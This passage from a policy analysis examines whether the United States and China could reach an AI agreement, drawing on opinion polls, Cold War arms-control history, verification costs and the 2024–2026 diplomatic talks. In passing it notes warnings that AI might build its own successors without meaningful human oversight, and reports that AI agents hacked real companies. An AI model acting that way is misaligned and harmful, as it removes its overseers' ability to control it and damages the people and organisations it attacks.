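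*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international to national regulation of AI. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was weakest in the two countries whose consent to an agreement matters most. It is unclear whether Chinese respondents were simply repeating the official position. Beijing has been promoting a world AI organisation since 2025 but also insists on national sovereignty, so a cautious respondent could have given either answer.

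Chinese leaders watch public opinion, particularly online, but they don't face elections and can censor a campaign they dislike. The views of scientists with access to officials are likely to matter more.

### What scientists, companies and legislators have asked for

Elite opinion has changed more visibly than public opinion. Four statements show how, although they ask for different things.

| Date | Who made it | What they asked for | A slowdown now? |
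|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Scientists and public figures, in a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support | Only for superintelligence |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic | A globally coordinated mechanism for a pause | No |
| 28 July 2026 | Over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, in "Pacing the Frontier" | American support for an international effort to build the tools for slowing down | No |
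| 3 September 2026 | Five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California | A framework for pacing development, which the companies would negotiate together and third parties could verify | Yes, once the companies agree on terms |

The October statement brought together people who rarely agree, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. It did not specify who would enforce the ban it called for. Anthropic was the first leading developer to call for a way to pause. At the same time, it disclosed that its Claude model was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

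The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" AI that automates its own development, so that governments could use them later if necessary. News reports sometimes presented it as a call to slow down, but Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy expert who had spoken to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained the same day that rival laboratories talked too much about doom.

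The legislators Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) went further in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, asking the companies to set up their framework immediately because AI agents had hacked real companies. They wanted the companies to work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for more capable systems, but did not regard this as a substitute for government action. By early October, Ortutay and Sanders were reporting that leaders of AI companies had also called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

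### Objections to the statements

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects three criticisms of "Pacing the Frontier", including one from the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. The signers largely accept his premise. They acknowledge that no company or country will slow down alone, so they want international tools that would let each side check the other. Engineers could start building these tools before China agreed to slow down, although the tools wouldn't make it agree.

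Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". The leading companies could avoid the disadvantage of stopping alone by negotiating with one another, as the legislators proposed, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. A deal would also leave out Chinese developers and any American company that refused to join. Sinofsky is still partly right, because OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face breach, which shows that a company can exercise some restraint without waiting for the federal government to act.

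Critics also suspect that large companies want rules because rules keep out smaller competitors. That danger depends on the rule. An expensive licence could keep them out, but a high compute threshold would mostly bind the largest developers. The Montreal Protocol worked even though DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs.

The suspicion makes company leaders poor advocates to the public. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of adults had little or no trust in them. They have more influence with officials, who depend on their technical knowledge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that he had discussed with the White House the need to slow development. But the incident channel that followed in September provides no way to slow development.

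### The nuclear freeze movement

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is an example of what can happen when people both want limits and care about them. In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Around 160 town meetings in Vermont endorsed the idea in March 1982. In June up to a million people demonstrated in New York for disarmament, and that autumn voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. About 70 per cent of Americans supported it in polls.

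President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze, which he said would lock in Soviet advantages. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, 278 to 149. Later that month it voted to fund flight tests of the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

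Support for a nuclear freeze was also more conditional than it looked. In a New York Times/CBS News poll in May 1982, 72 per cent favoured a freeze, but support fell well below half when interviewers added that the Soviet Union might be able to cheat undetected. Support for an AI treaty could easily fall in the same way.

The nuclear freeze movement had some influence. Reagan's administration opened talks on long-range nuclear weapons in June 1982, and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that public pressure made them start sooner. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, recalled that officials had seen the movement as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. They responded by negotiating and by speaking more about peace, which required them to give up much less than a freeze would have.

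Reagan signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles in 1987, after the antinuclear movement had faded and the Soviet Union had a new leader. Campaigners can claim some credit for making arms control popular, but their work doesn't explain why the Soviet Union agreed. The Soviet government had faced no similar pressure at home, where the police harassed and arrested members of a small independent peace group. American campaigners for an AI treaty also can't rely on a similar movement in China to press its government.

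### The weakest link

The main obstacle to turning public opinion into a signed agreement is that leaders risk little politically by ignoring the public. About as many Americans want AI to slow down as wanted a nuclear freeze, but far fewer seem to treat it as a priority. Even if they came to care as much, the freeze suggests that a president could satisfy many of them with talks alone. The freeze campaigners also had one proposal short enough for a ballot paper, whereas people now calling for restraint on AI variously want a ban, a mechanism, a set of tools or a deal between companies.

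Elite opinion can partly bypass this problem, because officials who are worried themselves don't need voters to push them. According to Nolan, the Trump administration generally opposed regulation but delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 because of what the models could do. It didn't need China's consent for that, but an agreement requires Chinese leaders to be worried too, and American voters can't punish them if they aren't.

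## Changes of leader and government

Public opinion rarely forces a president to change position on arms control, but an election can replace the president. New leaders have not spent years defending the old policy, and they can blame its failures on someone else. A rival government may also be more willing to try again with a leader it does not yet distrust. But a new leader may also drop an agreement that a predecessor had nearly finished.

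### Research on hawks, doves and successors

Political scientists have long asked why Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, was the president who opened relations with China in 1972. The usual answer is that voters and most legislators know less about a rival than the president does. They suspect that a dove, who prefers compromise, would make a deal even if it were unsafe, while a hawk, who prefers confrontation, would presumably make one only with good reason.

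Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, turn this argument into a formal model. Politicians value the resources their country doesn't spend on its military, plus its share of whatever it and its rival are competing for:

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

Here m and r are the shares of resources that the country and its rival spend on their militaries, and g is higher for hawks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both countries spend 0.25 and a treaty would cut both to 0.15. If the rival complies, every politician gains 0.10. If the rival cheats and stays at 0.25, the country still saves 0.10, but its share of the prize falls from 0.5 to 0.375, a loss of 0.125 × g to the politician. A president whose g is below 0.8 would sign even when expecting the rival to cheat, so senators learn nothing from the signature. A president whose g is 1.2 would sign only if the rival seemed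 trustworthy.

Doves can still get treaties approved, but they have to offer well-informed, hawkish senators more in return, usually extra spending on weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. Nixon had no trouble with SALT I, and neither did George W. Bush with a nuclear treaty in 2002. Carter had nearly won support for SALT II by offering a larger defence budget when a series of crises made the necessary concessions too large. Barack Obama won approval of New START in 2010, by 71 votes to 26, after agreeing to modernise the American nuclear arsenal. Two pairs of treaties are not much evidence, and the presidents who conceded more were both Democrats. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that hawkishness and partisanship may be impossible to tell apart.

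Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. Autocrats don't have to convince voters, and the senior officials who could remove them usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge policy for themselves. A dovish autocrat can therefore act on those views. On this theory, rivals make peace most easily when a hawk leads the democracy and a dove leads the autocracy. Goldfien tests it on Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and on Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt in the late 1970s. Both pairs made peace, so the cases show how the theory could work but not how often such pairs fail to do so.

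Turnover looks less helpful in studies with more cases. Using data on multilateral treaties since the Cold War, Bohmelt (2019), in *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover*, found that ratification became less likely when a new leader relied on different social groups for support than the predecessor had. But the study covers only predecessors who had plausibly favoured the treaty, so it can't show how often turnover creates an opportunity for agreement.

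New leaders may also try to look tough at first. Cathy Wu, Amanda Licht and Scott Wolford studied disputes between rival countries from 1918 to 2007. According to Binghamton University, they found that disputes escalated more often after a democracy's government changed hands between parties, or when a new autocrat had close ties to the previous regime. A rival doesn't know how firm a new leader is, which gives the leader a reason to avoid making concessions early. The first months of a new government could be a bad time to ask for a treaty, even if the change of government eventually makes one possible.

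### Whether Able Archer frightened anyone into a treaty

The INF Treaty of December 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A popular account traces it to a scare over Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters practised ordering nuclear strikes. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner two months before, killing 269 people, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. In this account, Soviet leaders wrongly believed the exercise was cover for a real attack, and Reagan was so shaken to learn this that he turned to diplomacy.

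Some Soviet forces certainly reacted. A 1990 report by a presidential intelligence board, partly reproduced by the Office of the Historian, found that Soviet units had moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the forces that would use them. Most flights stopped for a week, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. The full report, quoted by National Security Archive (2025), concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

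Soviet leaders seem to have been much calmer. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* draws on archives from across the former Soviet bloc. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, spent its first meeting after the exercise on domestic business. Gorbachev, then a member, said that the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention. The alert also ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, when frightened commanders should have been most watchful. Local commanders could have been nervous while the leadership was not, so the two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Miles has the better evidence on whether the Soviet Union came close to attacking, because the American board was inferring Soviet thinking from outside.

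Reagan's beliefs matter more for the treaty. The Office of the Historian found almost no record that anyone told him of the Soviet alert at the time. Yet on 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them nobody intended to attack them. His staff began drafting a conciliatory speech that month. On 16 January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, he said on television that the United States wanted "genuine cooperation". According to the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, the political scientist Beth Fischer regards this as the moment Reagan began seeking better relations.

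Reagan had other reasons to soften his tone. He faced an election in 1984 and pressure from the nuclear freeze movement, and a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas had left him "greatly depressed". Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, thinks Reagan had wanted to talk to Soviet leaders since his first days in office. Able Archer may have strengthened that wish but probably didn't create it.

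The new tone did not lead to negotiations. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the missile talks on 23 November 1983, as the American missiles began to arrive, and there were no such talks in 1984, according to the Department of Defense. The Soviet news agency dismissed Reagan's speech as propaganda.

### What Gorbachev changed

In 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The 1987 treaty was essentially that proposal, extended to shorter-range missiles. The Soviet position had therefore changed more than the American one, and a change in Reagan's feelings can't explain that.

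Gorbachev became Soviet leader on 11 March 1985. The talks resumed the next day, but the two foreign ministers had arranged this in January, so he cannot take credit for reopening them. He wavered over whether to reach an agreement on missiles in Europe separately from long-range weapons and Reagan's planned missile defences. In October 1985 he said a separate agreement was possible, but at the Reykjavik summit a year later he again made it conditional on the other issues. He dropped that condition in February 1987. National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) adds that he later agreed to destroy the SS-23, a missile the Soviet Union had only just deployed. He also accepted inspectors on Soviet territory, which Khrushchev had resisted in the test-ban talks.

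A new leader alone had not been enough to produce an agreement. The Soviet Union got three new leaders between November 1982 and March 1985. The first two, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, reached no agreement, although Andropov had also called for better relations.

Someone other than Gorbachev might eventually have made the same concessions. The Soviet economy was stagnating, and the American missiles gave Moscow a reason to trade. ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016) gives much of the credit to NATO's unity and to Gorbachev's conclusion that having no missiles on either side was better than facing the American ones. The National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987) records a Politburo meeting on 26 February 1987 at which even Andrei Gromyko, the veteran foreign minister whom Gorbachev had removed, suggested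 separating the European missiles from the other issues, though he called it a step backwards.

Still, Gorbachev's arrival explains the treaty far better than Able Archer does. His government made the concessions, while his predecessors had faced most of the same pressures and had not. Reagan mattered because he could win American approval. Leffler reports that Gorbachev believed a deal with Reagan would last, and the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

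### From Biden to Trump

Biden's government ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results and opened talks with China on AI. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and at first neglected the talks.

Three weeks later, France hosted the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. About sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for AI that is open, inclusive and safe. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The British government objected that the text was vague about global governance and contained too little on national security.

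The change of president could explain the American refusal. Britain had also changed government since Bletchley, but its refusal is harder to explain that way. Keir Starmer's Labour Party had won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the most powerful models, so the change should have made Britain more willing to sign. The refusals had little practical effect because the declaration set no limits.

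In 2026 the Trump administration changed its AI policy without a change of president. Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* that an order of 2 June lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch, under a voluntary framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. The Biden administration never took such drastic action against a commercial model. By September Trump had also agreed to the incident channel with China.

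The shift had limits. In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules, while Xi, according to EconoTimes, called for coordination on safety. The administration had become more willing to restrain American companies and talk to China, but not to accept a limit that China could verify. Policies made by executive action are also easy to reverse. In August, five Democratic senators complained about "constantly changing dictates from the White House".

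Trump and Xi superficially resemble Goldfien's ideal pair, a democratic hawk and an autocrat who asks for cooperation. But Xi has so far called for coordination without giving anything up, whereas Gorbachev gave up missiles. If Trump ever wanted a limit on AI, his reputation would help, because Republican senators would find it hard to call him soft on China. A Democratic president might have to win their votes by supporting more funding for military AI, which could undo part of what the treaty achieved.

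### How an American president can commit the country

| Route | Who must approve | Example | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | INF Treaty, 1987 | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Executive agreement with Congress | A majority in each house | SALT I freeze on missile launchers, 1972 | It expired after five years, as planned |
| Executive agreement by the president alone | The president | Paris climate agreement, 2016 | The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026 |
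| Political commitment | The president | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | The United States left in 2018 |

Treaties should outlast other kinds of agreement. Inkstick's *The Leftovers, Part I* notes that treaties have the force of law and that, at least in theory, every president respects them. But the Constitution explains how to join a treaty and not how to leave one, and Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty without a Senate vote after accusing Russia of breaking it. Even so, the treaty lasted 31 years, while the Iran deal, which was not a treaty, lasted less than three.

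Congress can make it harder for a president to leave a treaty. In 2023 it barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without either the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. Congress could protect an AI treaty in a similar way, although no court has decided whether such a law binds a president.

The quicker routes may not be available for every kind of limit. Under a 1961 law, a president needs a treaty or an act of Congress to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. It is unclear whether a compute threshold for commercial models would count as such a limit. If it didn't, a president could agree to one without Congress, but Chinese negotiators would know that the next president could abandon it just as easily, so they might offer only concessions they could quickly take back.

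### The political calendar

The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office on 3 January 2027. A treaty will still need votes from both parties, so a new majority in either house could more plausibly hold hearings, fund research on verification or turn the voluntary reviews into law. These steps don't require China's consent and could give American negotiators a starting point.

The Chinese Communist Party is due to hold its next congress in the autumn of 2027. Xi, who will be 74, could take a fourth term as party leader or promote a possible successor. If he stays, the congress will mainly change the officials around him, perhaps including those who deal with Washington on AI. A successor from his own circle might at first be cautious about agreements, since disputes have tended to escalate under autocrats with close ties to the previous regime.

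Americans elect a president on 7 November 2028, and the winner takes office on 20 January 2029. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected again. The INF Treaty entered into force about 15 months after Gorbachev dropped his main condition. At that pace, Trump and Xi would need a similar breakthrough by October 2027 for a treaty to take effect before Trump leaves office. This schedule is optimistic, because the INF negotiations had begun in 1981.

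If a treaty were signed later, the outgoing Senate could still vote on it after the election, as it did on New START in December 2010. Otherwise the decision would pass to a new president, and Bohmelt's findings suggest ratification would be less likely if that president came from the other party.

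## Whether AI cooperation needs better US–China relations

Even two leaders who want an agreement have to deal with the distrust between their countries. Some people conclude that a substantive AI agreement must wait for détente, a general easing of tension between the United States and China that goes well beyond AI. The argument has three premises:

1. A real agreement would expose sensitive facilities to a rival.
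2. Rivals accept this exposure only if they trust each other.
3. Only détente can create that trust.

An article in China-US Focus supports the second premise, arguing that both countries understand many of AI's risks but each judges any proposal by whether it would help the other side. The writer Robert Wright goes further in NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*. He expects AI to require increasingly detailed policy coordination, which he thinks hostile governments couldn't sustain. He wants deep economic, cultural and scientific contact between the two countries, partly because it would bring "organic transparency", an informal supplement to official inspections.

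### How much an agreement would expose

Countries expose almost nothing by making a promise about nuclear weapons or setting up an incident channel, but a limit on training exposes more because someone has to measure the training. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement under which both countries declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. Inspectors might need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same facts could show how quickly the country can mobilise computing power in a crisis, and which sites work for its armed forces. Unlike a missile silo, a data centre can serve both a bank and an intelligence agency.

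Chips might one day produce a cryptographic proof that a run stayed below the limit without revealing anything else. Daley considers this unproven against a hostile state, because researchers have measured such leaks in only six narrow tasks so far. Better AI would also let a rival learn more from the same records, perhaps years later. The first premise is therefore probably right about a substantive agreement, at least for now, and wrong about more modest ones.

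### Whether verification can replace trust

Many supporters of an agreement reject the second premise. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on verification because the parties don't trust each other. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant in an unofficial US–China dialogue on military AI describes the dialogue as a matter "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

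A simple calculation shows how far verification can replace trust. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 to a government if the rival complies, and undetected cheating would cost it 20. The government puts the chance of cheating at c, and inspections would catch a share d of it in time. Full inspection costs E in lost secrets, and lighter inspection costs proportionately less. The agreement is then worth

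3 − 20 × c × (1 − d) − E × d.

With c at 0.5 and E at 4, even perfect inspection leaves the agreement worth −1, so the government refuses. There are two ways to change its mind:

- Engineers find a less revealing method that cuts E to 2. The agreement is then worth signing if inspections catch more than 87.5 per cent of cheating.
- Relations improve until c falls to 0.1. The agreement is then worth 1 without any inspections.

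Either better US–China relations or better inspection technology could therefore make an agreement possible. The calculation probably understates the value of inspections, because a rival that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat.

But trust also affects how much verification a government demands. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that how much doubt is acceptable is a political judgement that instruments can't settle. When relations are bad, opponents can present every conceivable way of cheating as a reason to reject the agreement. Officials then ask for more access, which makes the rival more worried about spying, so it offers less. The United States and the Soviet Union had much the same trouble over test-ban inspections in 1963.

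### Agreements between hostile states

Rivals have signed agreements without détente, including the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. But most of these agreements exposed little of military value. Antarctic inspectors visited research stations, and governments could check compliance with the nuclear test ban from outside the other side's territory. The superpowers did not let each other's inspectors into their missile sites until the INF Treaty of 1987, when relations were improving quickly. This history therefore doesn't show whether rivals can reach an intrusive agreement without détente.

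The 2015 Iran nuclear deal fits the détente argument less well. Iran accepted intrusive inspections while on bad terms with the United States because it wanted relief from sanctions. Pressure can apparently replace trust, at least when only one side is inspected and that side is much weaker.

China has sometimes, but not always, let disputes over Taiwan halt its cooperation with the United States. It cut off several military and climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, concludes that AI talks cannot be fully separated from the wider relationship. Yet four months after China suspended the arms control talks, Xi joined Biden in a statement about AI and nuclear weapons.

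### What the two governments have put in writing

| Meeting | Result on AI | Did both governments put it in writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Yes, in separate statements with different emphases |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in separate summaries |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A plan for government talks | China announced it; the American fact sheet left it out |
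| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Yes, in almost identical words |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions, according to Trump and his treasury secretary | Apparently not |

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of the technology, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Chinese officials called the talks constructive in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) but also complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points out.

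American analysts blame a mismatch between the delegations. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, led policy on China and AI in Biden's National Security Council. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gives a similar account. The mismatch may have been less complete than these accounts suggest, because the White House's list of Chinese participants includes the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator.

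In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never said this before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each already wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons. If so, the statement shows that rivals can announce a shared policy, but not that either would accept a limit it disliked.

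The White House fact sheet on the Beijing summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft and $17 billion a year in farm goods but does not mention AI. China's foreign ministry announced the planned AI talks on 19 May, in a statement on gov.cn. Washington had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* appeared soon afterwards. Trump did tell reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

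By September, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and a Chinese State Council statement had both announced the incident channel and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The sentences quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* do not oblige either government to report an incident. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

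### What was agreed in Shenzhen

"Minimum guardrails" seems to be Trump's own phrase. BigGo Finance attributes it to an interview he gave NBC after meeting Xi on 19 November. In the interview, he added that "we didn't get into the definition", although he had first talked about guardrails in Beijing six months earlier.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific commitment on television the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". These promises are very different, since a ship's defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles would break the first but perhaps not the second.

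The Chinese account confirms neither version. In Xinhua's report of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain "under human control", but the report mentions no guardrails or agreement on military decisions. The leaders may well have agreed in conversation, but without a published text, neither government can hold the other to particular words. The Lima statement therefore remains the firmer commitment, although it covers only nuclear weapons.

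On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said on the day of the meeting that he opposed strong rules to "control and suppress SI" and would not allow them. Bessent argued that the military commitment had nothing to do with competition. That position is consistent, but it leaves the two countries with no agreement on the development of frontier AI.

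### Whether warmer relations have helped

Trump and Xi were on much better terms in 2026 than their governments had been during the trade war of spring 2025. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Yet the only written commitment on how either country may use AI still dates from 2024. If tension were the main obstacle to limits on AI, the commitments should have become stronger as relations improved.

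This is weak evidence against the détente argument, because the United States also changed presidents, and Trump is more hostile to global rules than Biden was. A friendly meeting between leaders also isn't the same as détente. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the analyst Paul Triolo wrote that the Beijing summit had not done much to strengthen a "fragile détente".

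Better relations seem to have helped the two sides talk. After Trump returned to office, a planned second round of the Geneva talks never took place. The two governments agreed to restart talks only after a trade truce in late 2025, although alarm over Mythos also pushed them to do so. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the planned talks as devoted exclusively to AI, but they took place within the trade consultations, as Global Times reported.

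The AI talks could benefit or suffer from being linked to trade. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues that the leaders should use their trade talks to negotiate a conditional treaty. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and Reuters expected its future to depend on a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses, officials may stop discussing AI as well.

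### Pressure or modest talks

American analysts mostly agree that the talks should cover model testing and the risk that criminals or terrorists will use models for cyberattacks or weapons, but they disagree about the purpose of the talks.

McGuire doubts that China will accept limits while it thinks it can catch up. He estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States, and that stricter chip controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both countries, and would expect superior American systems to catch them if they cheated. Until then, he would keep the talks narrow and refuse to discuss chips.

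This theory doesn't easily explain why the United States would agree to a deal. Daley points out that a country that expects a decisive lead has little reason to accept monitoring. An American government with a two-year lead might prefer to keep it. The nuclear precedents don't support McGuire either. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs in 1946 and could not persuade Stalin to accept controls, while the two countries signed SALT I when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in missiles. Triolo adds, in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, that openly trying to hold China back will make technical talks harder.

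Some hawks want a treaty anyway. Wright quotes the AI policy analyst Jeremie Harris, who expects the United States to need either a verifiable treaty with China or "sub-threshold warfare" (hostile acts short of open war). Harris considers verification very hard, but he doesn't think the two countries must first become friends.

Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, wants US–China talks limited to extreme risks. He thinks such talks have a better chance than in 2024 because China has begun to take those risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, now runs its own tests for them. He wants the two sides to compare how they test models but not share the prompts that extract dangerous information. He rejects both trading chips for safety and a broad détente in AI competition, which he calls "neither realistic nor desirable".

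MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, expect even less. They want technical experts to exchange good practice regularly, and each country to take precautions whether or not the other does. Red lines might come later, once the exchange had restored some trust. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* also recommends that officials talk without signing an agreement, because a rival could leave one or secretly cheat on it.

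A purely technical exchange would need very little détente and could make both countries' models safer. But it can't solve the problem that makes people want an agreement. A government that fears losing its lead will not hold back a valuable model just because its experts have learned a better way to test it.

### What Chinese scholars and officials want

The Chinese foreign ministry wants the two countries to cooperate on developing AI as well as governing it. Three researchers at Fudan University place AI within the "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability" that the leaders announced in May. They call chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity. From this point of view, when the United States proposes to discuss safety but not chips, it is asking China to help manage the risks of a technology that it is trying to keep China from getting.

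But the Fudan researchers do not insist on détente first. They think conditions for comprehensive cooperation are still limited and suggest starting with shared threats such as terrorism and attacks on financial systems. China Daily quotes a commentator, Teng, who compares this to Cold War cooperation on nuclear risks and calls it "responsible self-protection". Scholars at Tsinghua CISS think a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and propose that the two sides look for red lines both can accept.

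China also has its own reasons to want rules. Lizzi Lee writes in DigiChina's forum that Beijing worries about American companies building powerful hacking tools and denying China access to them, which would leave Chinese networks exposed. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US Launch AI Dialogue*, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February 2026, before Anthropic disclosed Mythos.

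American appeals to Cold War history can backfire in Beijing. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (QOSHE, 2026) describes an exchange in which its author reminded a Chinese counterpart that the superpowers had gradually learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." McGuire reports that Chinese military strategists also blame arms control for weakening the Soviet Union. Someone who believes this will see a request for limits as a trap, even if the two leaders are on friendly terms.

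Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) reverses the détente argument by asking whether talks on AI could stabilise the wider relationship. This is plausible if the talks produce something useful. A prompt, honest warning over the incident channel would probably build more trust than another summit, while concealing a serious incident would reduce trust.

### Trading chips for safety

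The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that he believes US chip controls have failed, and he thinks the United States should consider loosening them in exchange for an AI safety pact. The trade would offer Beijing something it has asked for since the Geneva talks and would not require either side to trust the other's intentions.

The exchange would be difficult to design. China could abandon a promise at any time, and the United States could not easily take back chips it had already delivered. Delivery in instalments, each dependent on inspections, would reduce this problem. But the chips would also help China train larger models, which a substantive agreement would have to limit.

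China's demand for the chips on offer may be weaker than Mallaby's proposal assumes. The Fudan researchers report that by May the United States had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Lee says Chinese officials had slowed earlier purchases because they feared dependence on American technology. In November Bessent was still describing a shortage of Chinese orders. Beijing might want a better chip or the machines to make its own, which would be much harder for an American president to offer.

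American rules also require the chips to pass through the United States for testing, and Chinese officials fear they could be tampered with there. They would probably have the same fear about chips designed to report how much training they had done, even though such chips could make a limit on training easier to verify.

### Whether other states could start

Other governments can cooperate on AI without waiting for the US and China to agree, but so far their groups have mostly formed around one or the other. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 without China, and that G7 members have discussed an American-led coalition to shape AI rules. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, according to Asia Times. Groups like these can agree on tests and standards, but they could also become rival blocs.

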